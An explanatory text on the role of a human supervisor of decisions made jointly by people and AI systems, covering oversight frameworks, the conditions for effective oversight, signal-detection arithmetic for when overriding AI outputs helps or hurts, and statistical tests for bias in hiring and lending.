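# Supervising decisions that people and AI make together: the role and the skills it requires

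## What a supervisor of shared decisions does, and how it differs from doing the task

At banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies, people and AI now make many decisions together. In a lending office, for example, a statistical model often turns an application into a credit score, and a loan officer weighs the score against the applicant's papers and circumstances before granting or refusing the loan. The officer deals with one applicant at a time, while a supervisor (many writers say overseer) is responsible for all the decisions that the model and the officers produce together, perhaps ten thousand a year. The supervisor checks whether the decisions are accurate, whether one group of applicants fares worse than another for no good reason, and whether the officers still read the papers or just copy the score. The job differs from the officer's even where the two share a screen and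 a professional background.

A European court case depended on this difference. SCHUFA, a German company, supplied banks with scores of their customers' creditworthiness, and a bank employee formally made each lending decision. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) reads the Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling as finding that employees relied on the score so systematically that their intervention was not meaningful, and the score was in effect the decision. No single file would have revealed this, because an employee may be right to agree with the score on any given application. Only someone who looks at thousands of applications can see that nobody ever disagrees with it.

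### Forms of hybrid decision

The bank's arrangement is a hybrid decision system, one in which AI and people each contribute to the same decisions. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of machine-learning research on such systems, describe each system by its task, its human and machine agents, the steps each carries out and the way they behave together. In the simplest kind the machine makes a prediction and a person accepts or rejects it. Slightly simplified, they write the person's part as a function:

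ρ : X × Y × Z × F → {accept, reject}

Here X is the data on the case, Y the machine's output, Z the expertise that only the person has, and F the machine itself. They add that the person often has no access to the machine or doesn't consider it, so F is left out. Much of the difference between using a system and supervising it is that a supervisor has to consider F. A loan officer can judge a file well from X, Y and Z without knowing how often the model errs or which applicants it gets wrong.

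Their scheme also includes two ways for people and machines to work together more closely. A routing rule can send each case to either the machine or a person, so that a dermatologist, for example, sees only the skin images that the model classifies with low confidence. The machine and the person can also go back and forth, with the machine showing its reasoning and the person correcting it.

Workplace arrangements vary more than this, and the arrangement determines which errors a person can see. When AI advises, as with the credit score, a person sees every case, along with a suggestion that may influence their view of it. When AI decides unless someone overrides it, cases go through by default. For example, an early-warning system in intensive care issues alerts on its own, and a clinician can change the priorities or the alarm thresholds. When AI passes hard cases to people, staff see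 the cases the software marked as uncertain but not its confident mistakes. Designers also have to build that handover deliberately. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes it as a common false assumption that systems will pass unusual situations to a human on their own.

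A recruiter who works down an AI ranking of job applicants and stops at the fiftieth name has rejected everyone below it on the ranking alone, even though sorting a queue looks like the most harmless use of AI. AI agents are programs that use tools to carry out several steps towards a goal. A person supervising one may see only the finished result, or a request for permission partway through.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

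Engineers and lawyers usually describe the person's role with a spatial phrase. A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions. A human in command decides what the system is for and whether to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a near equivalent of this last term, "over the loop", for someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

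People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" so loosely that Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the metaphor with a test: would there still be a decision if the person did nothing? If not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate, like a loan officer whose signature releases the money, however routine the signing has become. If so, but the person could have stopped or changed the decision, the person is on the loop and works as a switch, like a manager who can halt a batch of automatic approvals before the bank pays them out. An older scale of automation treats this difference as one more small step, from level five, where the computer acts if the human approves, to level six, where it acts unless the human vetoes in time.

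A supervisor can intervene at different times. They may watch live and stop a decision before it takes effect, review logs weekly and change how the system treats the next cases, or set limits before the system runs and revise them based on what happens. Baum and Laux illustrate the third approach with a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct it, although a person can adjust its sensitivity. They expect setting limits in advance to matter more with AI agents, which may act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to correct them step by step.

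Baum and Laux also argue that supervision belongs to the switch position, so having to click "approve" on every case does not make someone a supervisor. Punzi and colleagues, however, call that accept-or-reject step human oversight. The disagreement is partly about terminology. But an organisation that counts approval clicks as supervision may have nobody supervising, and on that practical point Baum and Laux have the stronger argument.

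### The task layer and the oversight layer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, describes more fully who does what. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation must assign to particular people. They monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that harms become rarer and less severe.

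Their framework has two layers. The task layer contains the job itself, the AI, the people who work with it (if any) and the organisation's rules for the work. The oversight layer contains the job of supervising the task layer, with its own people, tools and rules. One of their examples is the search for bleeding in head CT scans. In the task layer, a program highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and radiologists or emergency doctors interpret the images and decide on treatment. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change over time in the cases or the model that makes earlier test results unreliable. These two supervise how people use the software as well as the software itself, so they would also be responsible for addressing the problem if emergency doctors stopped opening the flagged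 scans on night shifts.

Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three levels, which they illustrate with a hiring example. Candidates record video interviews. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each candidate's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for candidates whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores.

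At the real-time level, a hiring manager gets a warning about sound quality or transcription errors and can ignore the score and assess that candidate unaided. At the systemic level, a technician tracks benchmarks over time, including shifts in the ratings of different subgroups, and can stop the scoring module. At the compliance level, an officer judges whether a reported pattern is unfair, and can also stop the module and propose a fix. The manager may suspect that an accent lowered one candidate's score, but only the technician has the figures to tell whether accents lower scores in general.

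In an office, real-time oversight is mostly case-level review, in which a supervisor checks one output at a time and accepts, changes or rejects it. The systemic and compliance levels make up system-level oversight, in which supervisors monitor patterns across many decisions and change the model, the rules or the workflow. All three levels follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, but at different speeds, and warnings can pass from any level to the others.

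Gaube and colleagues tried the scheme on paper for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. These exercises did not measure whether supervisors who work under such a plan catch more errors.

The hiring manager appears in both layers. Gaube and colleagues allow for this because the boxes in their diagram stand for roles, and one person can fill several. A radiologist who corrects a wrong AI finding and then reports that the tool keeps making the same mistake has done both jobs. Baum and Laux warn that someone who has to act for the process to run has an interest in its running smoothly and may lack the distance to judge it. Long use of a system can also shape a person's judgement. A clinician who has worked for years with an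 early-warning system may come to assess danger by the system's criteria, and then has a less independent view to check the system against. Often nobody else is available to supervise, and in a small lending office the loan officer may be the only candidate. In such cases, Baum and Laux suggest placing an independent supervisor at a higher level and showing the front-line worker where independent benchmarks disagree with the worker's own judgement.

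### Sheridan's supervisory functions

The distinction between supervising a machine and operating it is much older than current AI. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, reported on a workshop of nine experts concerned with power plants, aircraft and other automated processes. The term "supervisory control" rests on an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions, then report summaries of the results. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once, which means that supervising cannot consist of redoing every subordinate's job.

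They described the work as a cycle of five functions, which fits lending fairly well. The supervisor plans which applications the model may settle alone, instructs the computer by setting the score below which an application goes to an officer, monitors the results and makes small adjustments, intervenes by suspending automatic approvals when something goes wrong, and learns from the experience to plan better. The small adjustments happen at very short intervals, interventions lead to new instructions at intermediate ones, and learning changes the plan only at long ones. Sheridan, in *Automation*, gives a six-function version that adds diagnosing the problem between monitoring and intervening.

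The analogy with a power plant is weaker at the learning stage. A plant operator's instruments show the effect of an adjustment fairly soon. A bank discovers a bad loan only after months or years, and it may never learn that an applicant it refused was creditworthy. The supervisor of lending decisions therefore has to collect feedback that the plant operator can read off a display.

### Executing and supervising compared

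The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for EU institutions, makes the distinction in its layout. The first part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and mostly covers preparing the system's users. The second part applies only where operators are assigned to supervise the system and have the authority to intervene. Its questions cover whether those operators have a maximum workload per shift, are free of other tasks while supervising, and can halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. The table below combines the checklist with the framework of Gaube and colleagues.

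| | Executing the task | Supervising the system |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of attention | One application, scan or candidate | The pattern across many decisions, and the model, people and rules behind it |
| Goal | The right decision in this case, on time | Fewer and less severe harms from the whole arrangement |
| Information needed | The case file, the AI output, its stated confidence and reasons | Samples of logs covering favourable and unfavourable outcomes, error rates, results by group, records of overrides, complaints and appeals |
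| Time horizon | Until the case closes | From live monitoring to months or years of change in the cases and the model |
| Authority | Accept, change or reject one output | Override outputs, suspend the system, call for retraining, change rules or workflow |
| Measure of success | Accurate and timely decisions | Wrong outputs caught, few false alarms, and errors that do not come back |

The last row is the hardest to put into practice. The EDPS checklist offers two possible indicators: the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides (human decisions that depart from what the AI recommended or did). On its own, a low override frequency can mean either that the model is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking its output. To tell which, a supervisor needs some errors that are already known, so the checklist suggests inserting simulated anomalies into the work and recording how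 quickly and accurately operators respond.

The right-hand column requires three skills in particular. Detecting bias means finding out whether a system treats groups differently without justification, as the technician does when interview ratings shift between subgroups. Validating decisions means using evidence independent of the system to test whether its outputs are accurate and fair enough for their purpose. In the hiring case, the supervisor would need to check whether high scorers go on to do the job well, which can't be learned by reviewing the same scores again. Redesigning the process means changing it so that the error stops recurring, for instance by sending every recording with poor sound to a human assessor before the software scores it. Redesign is necessary because correcting individual cases leaves the underlying fault in place. According to the EDPS, a system that needs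 frequent human intervention to work properly has a design fault and should not be put into service until that fault is fixed.

### Why a person is there at all

Laws increasingly require a human supervisor without specifying the supervisor's purpose. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that unless the purpose is clear, nobody can tell whether adding a person has worked. They list nine possible purposes as examples, and one job often combines several of them.

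The most obvious purpose is to correct plain mistakes, bias, and outputs that are right in general but wrong in the circumstances. A program's estimate of a treatment's risk may depend on blood transfusions being available, and a physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust for that. A person can also provide resilience by taking over or shutting the system down in an emergency, justify a decision by giving reasons for it, and protect the dignity of those affected, who may object to being handled as data. Someone may also be there to be accountable. Crootof and colleagues add humbler purposes: to slow a process down, to preserve a job, to link the system with the people who use it, or merely to show that something was done about the risks of automation. They suspect that many humans in the loop now serve this last purpose, but they give no count.

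To illustrate correction, they cite Michigan's unemployment agency, whose MIDAS software accused claimants of fraud and began to seize wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 per cent were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap does not show exactly how much review helped. Even with human review, a 44 per cent error rate is unacceptable when people are being accused of fraud.

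The purposes also conflict with one another. Adjusting decisions to individual circumstances can make them fairer to the person concerned, but doing so habitually destroys the advantage of treating like cases alike. Keeping doctors in their jobs protects the doctors, but may harm patients if the doctors make the results worse. A person who gives reasons for a decision can make it seem more legitimate without making it better, especially if they made up the reasons afterwards to explain an output they do not understand.

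Accountability conflicts most sharply with the other purposes. Holding a supervisor responsible is fair if the supervisor has the power, information, judgement and time to change the outcome. Without these, the supervisor becomes what the researchers M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", taking blame that belongs to those who designed, bought or deployed the system. Such a post can serve an employer well without improving accuracy. Anyone taking on the work would do well to ask which purpose it serves, because each purpose needs a different measure of performance. For example, a bank that employs a supervisor to slow down risky approvals should not judge that supervisor by the number of files cleared per hour.

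Correction fails if the person goes along with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, credits the concept to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. People with this bias can overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or act on wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both errors.

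People should often agree with a good system, so agreement alone is not a sign of automation bias. One stricter measure, which *Stuck on Suggestions* takes from an earlier review, counts only the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. Workplace records seldom include the first judgement, so these cases can seldom be counted. In Durham, England, police officers used a tool called HART from 2017 to help assess whether suspects would reoffend. The EDPS reports that they frequently followed its recommendation and calls this a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement alone cannot show how often officers gave up a better judgement. Whether or not they did, the EDPS's advice still applies that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should supervise the system as if it were deciding by itself.

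## What theory says a supervisor needs to catch a wrong output

Watching a system closely does no good unless the supervisor can recognise a wrong output and do something about it. According to the EDPS, people often wrongly assume that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have "fitting intentions". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for a person to be able to reduce the risks of an AI system, and defines a supervisor as effective if and only if all four hold. The supervisor needs causal power (the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see that something is wrong and what would help), self-control (command of their own attention and actions) and fitting intentions (the wish to do the job properly).

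### Four ways to fail

A supervisor who sees a factory robot's arm swing towards a colleague and knows exactly what to do, but whose stop button no longer works, lacks only causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option, and they extend the idea to workplaces where the supervisor's actions are ignored by default. How much power is enough depends on the setting. The robot's supervisor needs a stop button or manual controls, while for software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the supervisor can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

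A supervisor can have every other advantage and still lack epistemic access. A rested, conscientious physician with full authority to reject an AI diagnosis will still approve wrong ones if the tool has begun to malfunction and each output looks plausible on its own. The experiment in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that physicians may find such malfunctions hard to detect, and that hospitals and developers with monitoring tools may be better able to detect them.

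The example for self-control is a supervisor of a fleet of self-driving vehicles who has the controls, the displays and good intentions. The work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, so the supervisor isn't paying attention when the month's only emergency occurs. Severe lack of sleep would have the same effect. The conditions overlap here because an inattentive supervisor also fails to learn about the emergency. Sterz and colleagues accept that a supervisor often needs self-control before they can have knowledge and power.

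Their example of unfitting intentions is a racist who supervises a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings of applicants of colour. This person may know the system well, and every override takes effect. Most employers are more likely to face a milder form of the problem. An HR manager who has to both invite the best candidates and correct unfairness in the AI's shortlist may find that the only way to correct it is to invite someone who looks less suitable. A manager in that position could leave the shortlist unchanged without being malicious.

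A competent supervisor knows what to do and can do it. The other four conditions already cover most of this, so competence is not a fifth condition. Sterz and colleagues note that the first three conditions are roughly what philosophers require for moral responsibility, so they define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, the "liability sponge" is not morally responsible for the harm, whatever a court may decide. People in that position seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

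The definition is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success. It requires "sufficient" knowledge, which Sterz and colleagues define as knowing enough to achieve the objective. An employer therefore can't tell in advance whether a given supervisor knows enough. The researchers say they deliberately left the amount unspecified because hospitals and warehouses need different standards.

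### From four conditions to five checks

Gaube and colleagues build on the four conditions and divide the supervisor's work into monitoring and intervening, which together have five preconditions. To monitor, the supervisor must have information available, detect it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the supervisor must be capable of acting, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. The table compares these preconditions with the four conditions and gives examples from a lending office.

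| Precondition | Condition it mainly serves | How it could fail in a lending office |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Epistemic access | The supervisor cannot open the records of which borrowers later defaulted |
| The supervisor detects it | Epistemic access, self-control | A warning about missing income data is one of forty on the screen |
| The supervisor interprets it correctly | Epistemic access | The supervisor puts a run of refusals down to a bad month, when the model has changed |
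| The supervisor is capable of acting | Causal power, fitting intentions | The supervisor may comment on a score but has no permission to change it |
| An intervention is feasible | Causal power | The only action on offer is to halt all lending |

The fit is imperfect because Gaube and colleagues tie monitoring to epistemic access and intervention to causal power, but give self-control and intentions no row of their own. They treat attention and motivation as influences on detection, and willingness as part of capability. Willingness here covers tolerance for risk and a feeling of responsibility, so the racist admissions supervisor, who is willing to act, could pass all five checks. An employer using the list should ask about motives separately, as their template for documenting oversight does.

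The list improves on the four conditions in one respect, by separating three faults that all look like ignorance but need different remedies. If the supervisor can't get the default records, training in how to read them won't help. If the warning is buried among forty others, more data will make it harder to find. Even a supervisor with good information and time to read it must still decide how much suspicion justifies acting, which is the subject of a separate theory.

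### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory describes how people make yes-or-no judgements from uncertain evidence, such as whether a medical test shows disease. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Suppose every output arouses some suspicion in the supervisor. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look odd. The supervisor flags every output above a certain level of suspicion. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs the supervisor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs flagged.

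Two separate things produce these rates. Sensitivity is how well the supervisor can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The threshold (response bias, in the theory's terms) is how much suspicion the supervisor requires before flagging. Lowering the threshold raises hits and false alarms together, and only greater sensitivity can raise the first without the second. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of people's work with AI, use the standard measure of sensitivity:

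d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A supervisor with a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent has a d′ of about 1.8. With the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, d′ is about 2.6. A supervisor who flags outputs at random has a d′ of zero.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that simple accuracy does not separate sensitivity from the threshold. This makes accuracy particularly misleading in supervision, where wrong outputs are usually rare. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a supervisor who never flags anything classifies 95 per cent of outputs correctly but catches none of the wrong ones.

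Distinguishing sensitivity from the threshold also helps in choosing a remedy. Training and better cues should mainly improve sensitivity. Sterz and colleagues recommend practice on known system errors, and in two experiments in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2024), both the information people received beforehand and its presentation during the task significantly changed how well they detected errors. Incentives mostly move the threshold. A supervisor who has to write a report after every override, or whose employer rewards fast approvals, may let doubtful outputs through. Paying only for errors caught would encourage too many flags, since the easiest way to catch every error is to flag everything. Peh and colleagues therefore place true but surprising statements next to the errors in their test, and score candidates on not flagging them.

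Heavy workload can damage both. A supervisor with less time gathers less evidence on each output, and a tired one may stop objecting. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

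The design of an AI aid can unintentionally change how much evidence people require before deciding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that this can happen while people's accuracy looks the same, and that expertise in the subject does not prevent it. An employer who compares two interfaces on accuracy alone could overlook that people miss more errors with one and make more needless corrections with the other.

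For unfairness, someone has to decide what counts as an error before any of these rates can be calculated. Langer and colleagues stress that the supervisor needs a chosen standard of fairness. If two supervisors use different standards, one can record a hit and the other a false alarm for the same refused loan.

### When overriding makes things worse

For example, a supervisor might review 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and reverse every output they flag. With a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, they would fix 35 of the 50 errors but also reverse 95 of the 950 correct outputs. The 15 errors they missed and the 95 they created come to 110, more than double the number of wrong decisions without supervision. If their false-alarm rate were 2 per cent, they would wrongly reverse 19 correct outputs, and the total would fall to 34.

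The general rule takes two lines. Let p be the base rate of error, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. For each output, overriding removes pH errors on average and adds (1 − p)F. If both kinds of error cost the same, overriding helps only when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, or:

H / F > (1 − p) / p

With 5 per cent of outputs wrong, the right-hand side is 0.95 divided by 0.05, which is 19. The first supervisor's ratio is 7 and the second's is 35. In other words, more than half of the outputs that a supervisor reverses must have been wrong. The first supervisor reverses 130 outputs, of which 35, or 27 per cent, were wrong.

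Telling this supervisor to be more cautious about flagging outputs has limited benefit. If suspicion follows the usual pair of equal bell curves and d′ stays at 1.8, a threshold strict enough to reduce false alarms to 2 per cent also reduces the hit rate to about 40 per cent. The supervisor then fixes 20 errors and spoils 19 correct outputs, leaving 49 errors in total, hardly better than leaving the AI alone. At the best possible threshold, the supervisor flags about 17 outputs in 1,000 and misses more than three-quarters of the errors, leaving a total of about 44. Reducing the total to 34 requires better sensitivity.

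Costs are seldom equal. If reversing a correct output costs C_F and leaving a wrong one in place costs C_M, the rule becomes:

H / F > (1 − p) / p × C_F / C_M

Suppose the system screens scans for a dangerous bleed, and leaving a wrong output in place does ten times as much harm as reversing a correct one. The required ratio drops from 19 to 1.9, and the supervisor with 10 per cent false alarms is now useful. Counting each reversal of a correct output as one unit of harm, the total falls from 500 to 245, even though the number of errors more than doubles. Now suppose instead that reversing a correct output does four times as much harm as missing a wrong one, perhaps because it freezes a family's benefits. The required ratio is then 76, and even the supervisor with 2 per cent false alarms does more harm than good.

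Peh and colleagues' formula for the best threshold contains the same quantity, but adds the benefits of right calls to the costs of wrong ones. The supervisor should flag an output only if the evidence is that many times more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one. The break-even rule applies the number to a supervisor's whole record, while the threshold formula applies it to the next case. An organisation that tells its supervisors to "use their judgement" also needs to tell them how often the system errs and what each mistake costs, because their judgement depends on those numbers.

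### The better the AI, the harder the job

As the AI improves, p falls and the required ratio rises quickly. The table's figures hold if costs are equal and the supervisor still catches 70 per cent of the errors.

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Hit rate must exceed false-alarm rate by a factor of | False-alarm rate must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 17.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 7.8% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.7% |
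| 1% | 99 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.07% |

A supervisor who reduced errors with last year's model can therefore add errors with this year's, even if the supervisor hasn't changed. With a d′ of 1.8 and an AI that errs once in a hundred outputs, even the ideal threshold only reduces errors from 10 to about 9.8 per 1,000 outputs, so a supervisor who overrides single outputs on their own judgement contributes almost nothing.

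In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* uses an imaginary hospital to raise the question of how often doctors will be able to tell which of an AI's diagnoses are wrong, if the AI is correct in 90 per cent of cases and the doctors in 80 per cent. Suppose the diagnosis is a yes or a no, the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and the doctor overrides the AI whenever the two disagree. In 1,000 cases, the doctor corrects 80 of the AI's 100 errors but changes 180 of its 900 correct answers to wrong ones. That leaves 200 errors, as many as the doctor would make without the AI.

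A supervisor who is less accurate than the system should overrule only some of the outputs they disagree with. The model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also implies this: a person about as accurate as the AI does best with no leaning either way, while a less accurate person does best by leaning towards acceptance. Leaning this way resembles automation bias, except that the supervisor still checks the output and accepts it despite their doubts only when the evidence against it is weak.

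The supervisor should also apply different standards to different outputs. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes an ideal human who uses one threshold when the system has raised an alert and another when it has not. A bank, for example, might find that 2 per cent of its model's approvals and 15 per cent of its refusals are wrong. With equal costs, the supervisor would need a likelihood ratio above 49 to overturn an approval, but only above about 5.7 to overturn a refusal.

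### Investigating before overturning

The calculations so far assume that the supervisor reverses every output they flag, but in most jobs they have other options. The interventions that Gaube and colleagues list include flagging a case and passing it to someone else, neither of which makes a correct output wrong. Suppose the supervisor who flags 130 outputs in 1,000, of which 35 are wrong, investigates each one, and that the investigation confirms 90 per cent of the real errors and clears 90 per cent of the correct outputs. They now fix between 31 and 32 errors and make between 9 and 10 correct outputs wrong, which leaves 28 errors. Investigating first nearly halves the number of errors, which doubled when the supervisor reversed every flagged output, even though their first impressions are no more accurate.

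This works because the ratios multiply. The first look has a ratio of 7 and the investigation has a ratio of 9, so together they have a ratio of 63, well above 19. The ratios multiply only if the investigation brings fresh evidence, such as from a call to the applicant's employer. A supervisor who rereads the same file, or asks the same AI to explain itself, is likely to repeat the first mistake with more confidence.

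Escalating has a similar advantage, because a mistaken question takes a few minutes of a colleague's time, while a mistaken cancellation may do a customer more serious harm. Peh and colleagues count holding or cancelling an action that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and they would have the person raise the doubt with whoever owns the decision instead.

Investigation takes time too, and when errors are rare enough, it takes more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates the break-even point for AI reviewers that check AI drafts, counting each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. With those figures, checking every line is worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds 4.5 per cent (27 minutes divided by 600). The reviewers, told the true rate, mostly checked everything or nothing and switched near the break-even point, although partial checks would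 have had some value. Human supervisors may not behave the same way, but checking takes them time too, which is a reason to investigate the outputs that look suspicious and leave most of the others alone.

Supervisors may also know things the AI does not. A loan officer who hears that the town's main factory is closing has evidence that was never in the application. Such knowledge can make supervisors useful even if they catch few errors. If they override only on evidence this strong, with a hit rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, they fix 5 errors in 1,000 outputs and spoil about 1 correct output. Their ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate is 100, far better than that of the colleague who catches 70 per cent. In theory, then, people less accurate than a system can still supervise it usefully, provided they know which of their doubts rest on something the system could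 not have seen.

The yes-or-no example makes supervision look easier than it often is, because when there are only two answers, rejecting the wrong one gives the right one. A diagnosis or a paragraph of a report can be wrong in many ways, so the supervisor may replace one wrong answer with another. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where the AI had low confidence, people adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion reached the correct answer only 29 per cent of the time. If only 29 per cent of hits led to a repair, the required ratio at a 5 per cent error rate would rise from 19 to about 66. Here again, it is often better to send the case to somebody who can solve it.

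Only measurement can show what hit rates and false-alarm rates real supervisors achieve. The example assumes a hit rate of 70 per cent, and assumes that it stays the same as the AI improves. The errors that remain in a better system may well be the ones that look most like correct answers, in which case the hit rate would fall as the required ratio rises. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that an employer can tick every item on a checklist, from the stop button to the training course, without showing that anyone catches errors. They also concede that proper tests are expensive and may not carry over from one workplace to another. Even a fairly careful test may not show whether a supervisor helps or harms. If a supervisor raises two false alarms on 100 outputs known to be correct, the true false-alarm rate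 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent, and in the example above the supervisor does more harm than good once that rate passes 3.7 per cent.

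## The statistics of detecting bias and validating decisions

Small samples are as much of a problem when a supervisor tests the AI as when an employer tests the supervisor. Bias is harder to find than ordinary error because it is a difference between groups. A loan refusal usually comes with a plausible reason, such as a short job history. Even if the reason is sound, the model may give it more weight for women than for men, and nobody can detect that from one woman's file.

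A single case is occasionally enough to reveal bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) gave some HR and banking professionals a tool that listed gender among the reasons for its advice, with plus signs for a man and minus signs for a woman. The professionals followed this tool as often as a fair one. When a tool doesn't display such reasons, a supervisor has to look for bias by counting decisions across many cases.

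### Selection rates and chance

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women for interview. Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.80. If 50 men and 50 women applied, the tool recommended 15 men and 12 women, and the whole gap is three people. The usual check for chance is a z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined, here 27 per cent. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time. With 50 applicants per group, z is about 0.7, and a tool that treated men and women identically would produce a gap this big about half the time. With 1,000 applicants per group and the same selection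 rates, z is about 3, and chance would produce such a gap about once in 400 times.

The small employer's result does not show that the tool is fair. With 50 applicants per group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.53. If the real rates are 30 and 24 per cent, a test of that size will detect the difference only about one time in ten. The employer would need about 855 applicants per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Many employers will never have that many for one job, so a finding of "no significant difference" from them is often very weak evidence that a tool is fair.

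### The four-fifths rule

US employers have a simpler test, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law against discrimination at work, adopted jointly with three other agencies in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The hiring tool just passes, because its 24% rate for women is exactly four-fifths of the highest rate, 30%, and only a lower ratio fails. If the tool had recommended 11 women out of 50 instead of 12, the ratio would be 0.73 and it would fail.

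The four-fifths rule raises many false alarms in small samples, where one person can change the result. If the tool selected men and women at the same true rate of 27 per cent, samples of 50 per group would still break the rule nearly half the time. The simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* showed the same problem, and adding a significance test removed many of the false alarms. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the ratio instead, because even minor gaps become statistically significant once samples run into the thousands. With 20,000 applicants per group, for example, rates of 30 and 29 per cent differ significantly. A supervisor therefore needs the ratio to judge the size of a gap and the test to judge whether it is likely to be real. The EEOC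 guidelines let agencies disregard large gaps based on small numbers and pursue smaller ones that are both statistically and practically significant.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the supervisor counts. If a bank approves 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, the approval ratio is a comfortable 0.92, but the bank refuses the second group five times as often as the first.

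Pooling data across jobs enlarges the sample but can hide bias in individual jobs. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had scored for 156 employers, using online games that measure traits such as processing speed. Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately and counted it as failing if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 failed. Hundreds of tests will produce some failures by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings, and 10.6 per cent of the positions still failed. About a quarter of all applications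 from Black applicants went to those positions.

Race was missing for about 60 per cent of the applicants in these records. Bommasani and colleagues expect they underestimated the problem, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave their race. Many supervisors will also be missing data on group membership, and they can't run most of the tests in this section without it.

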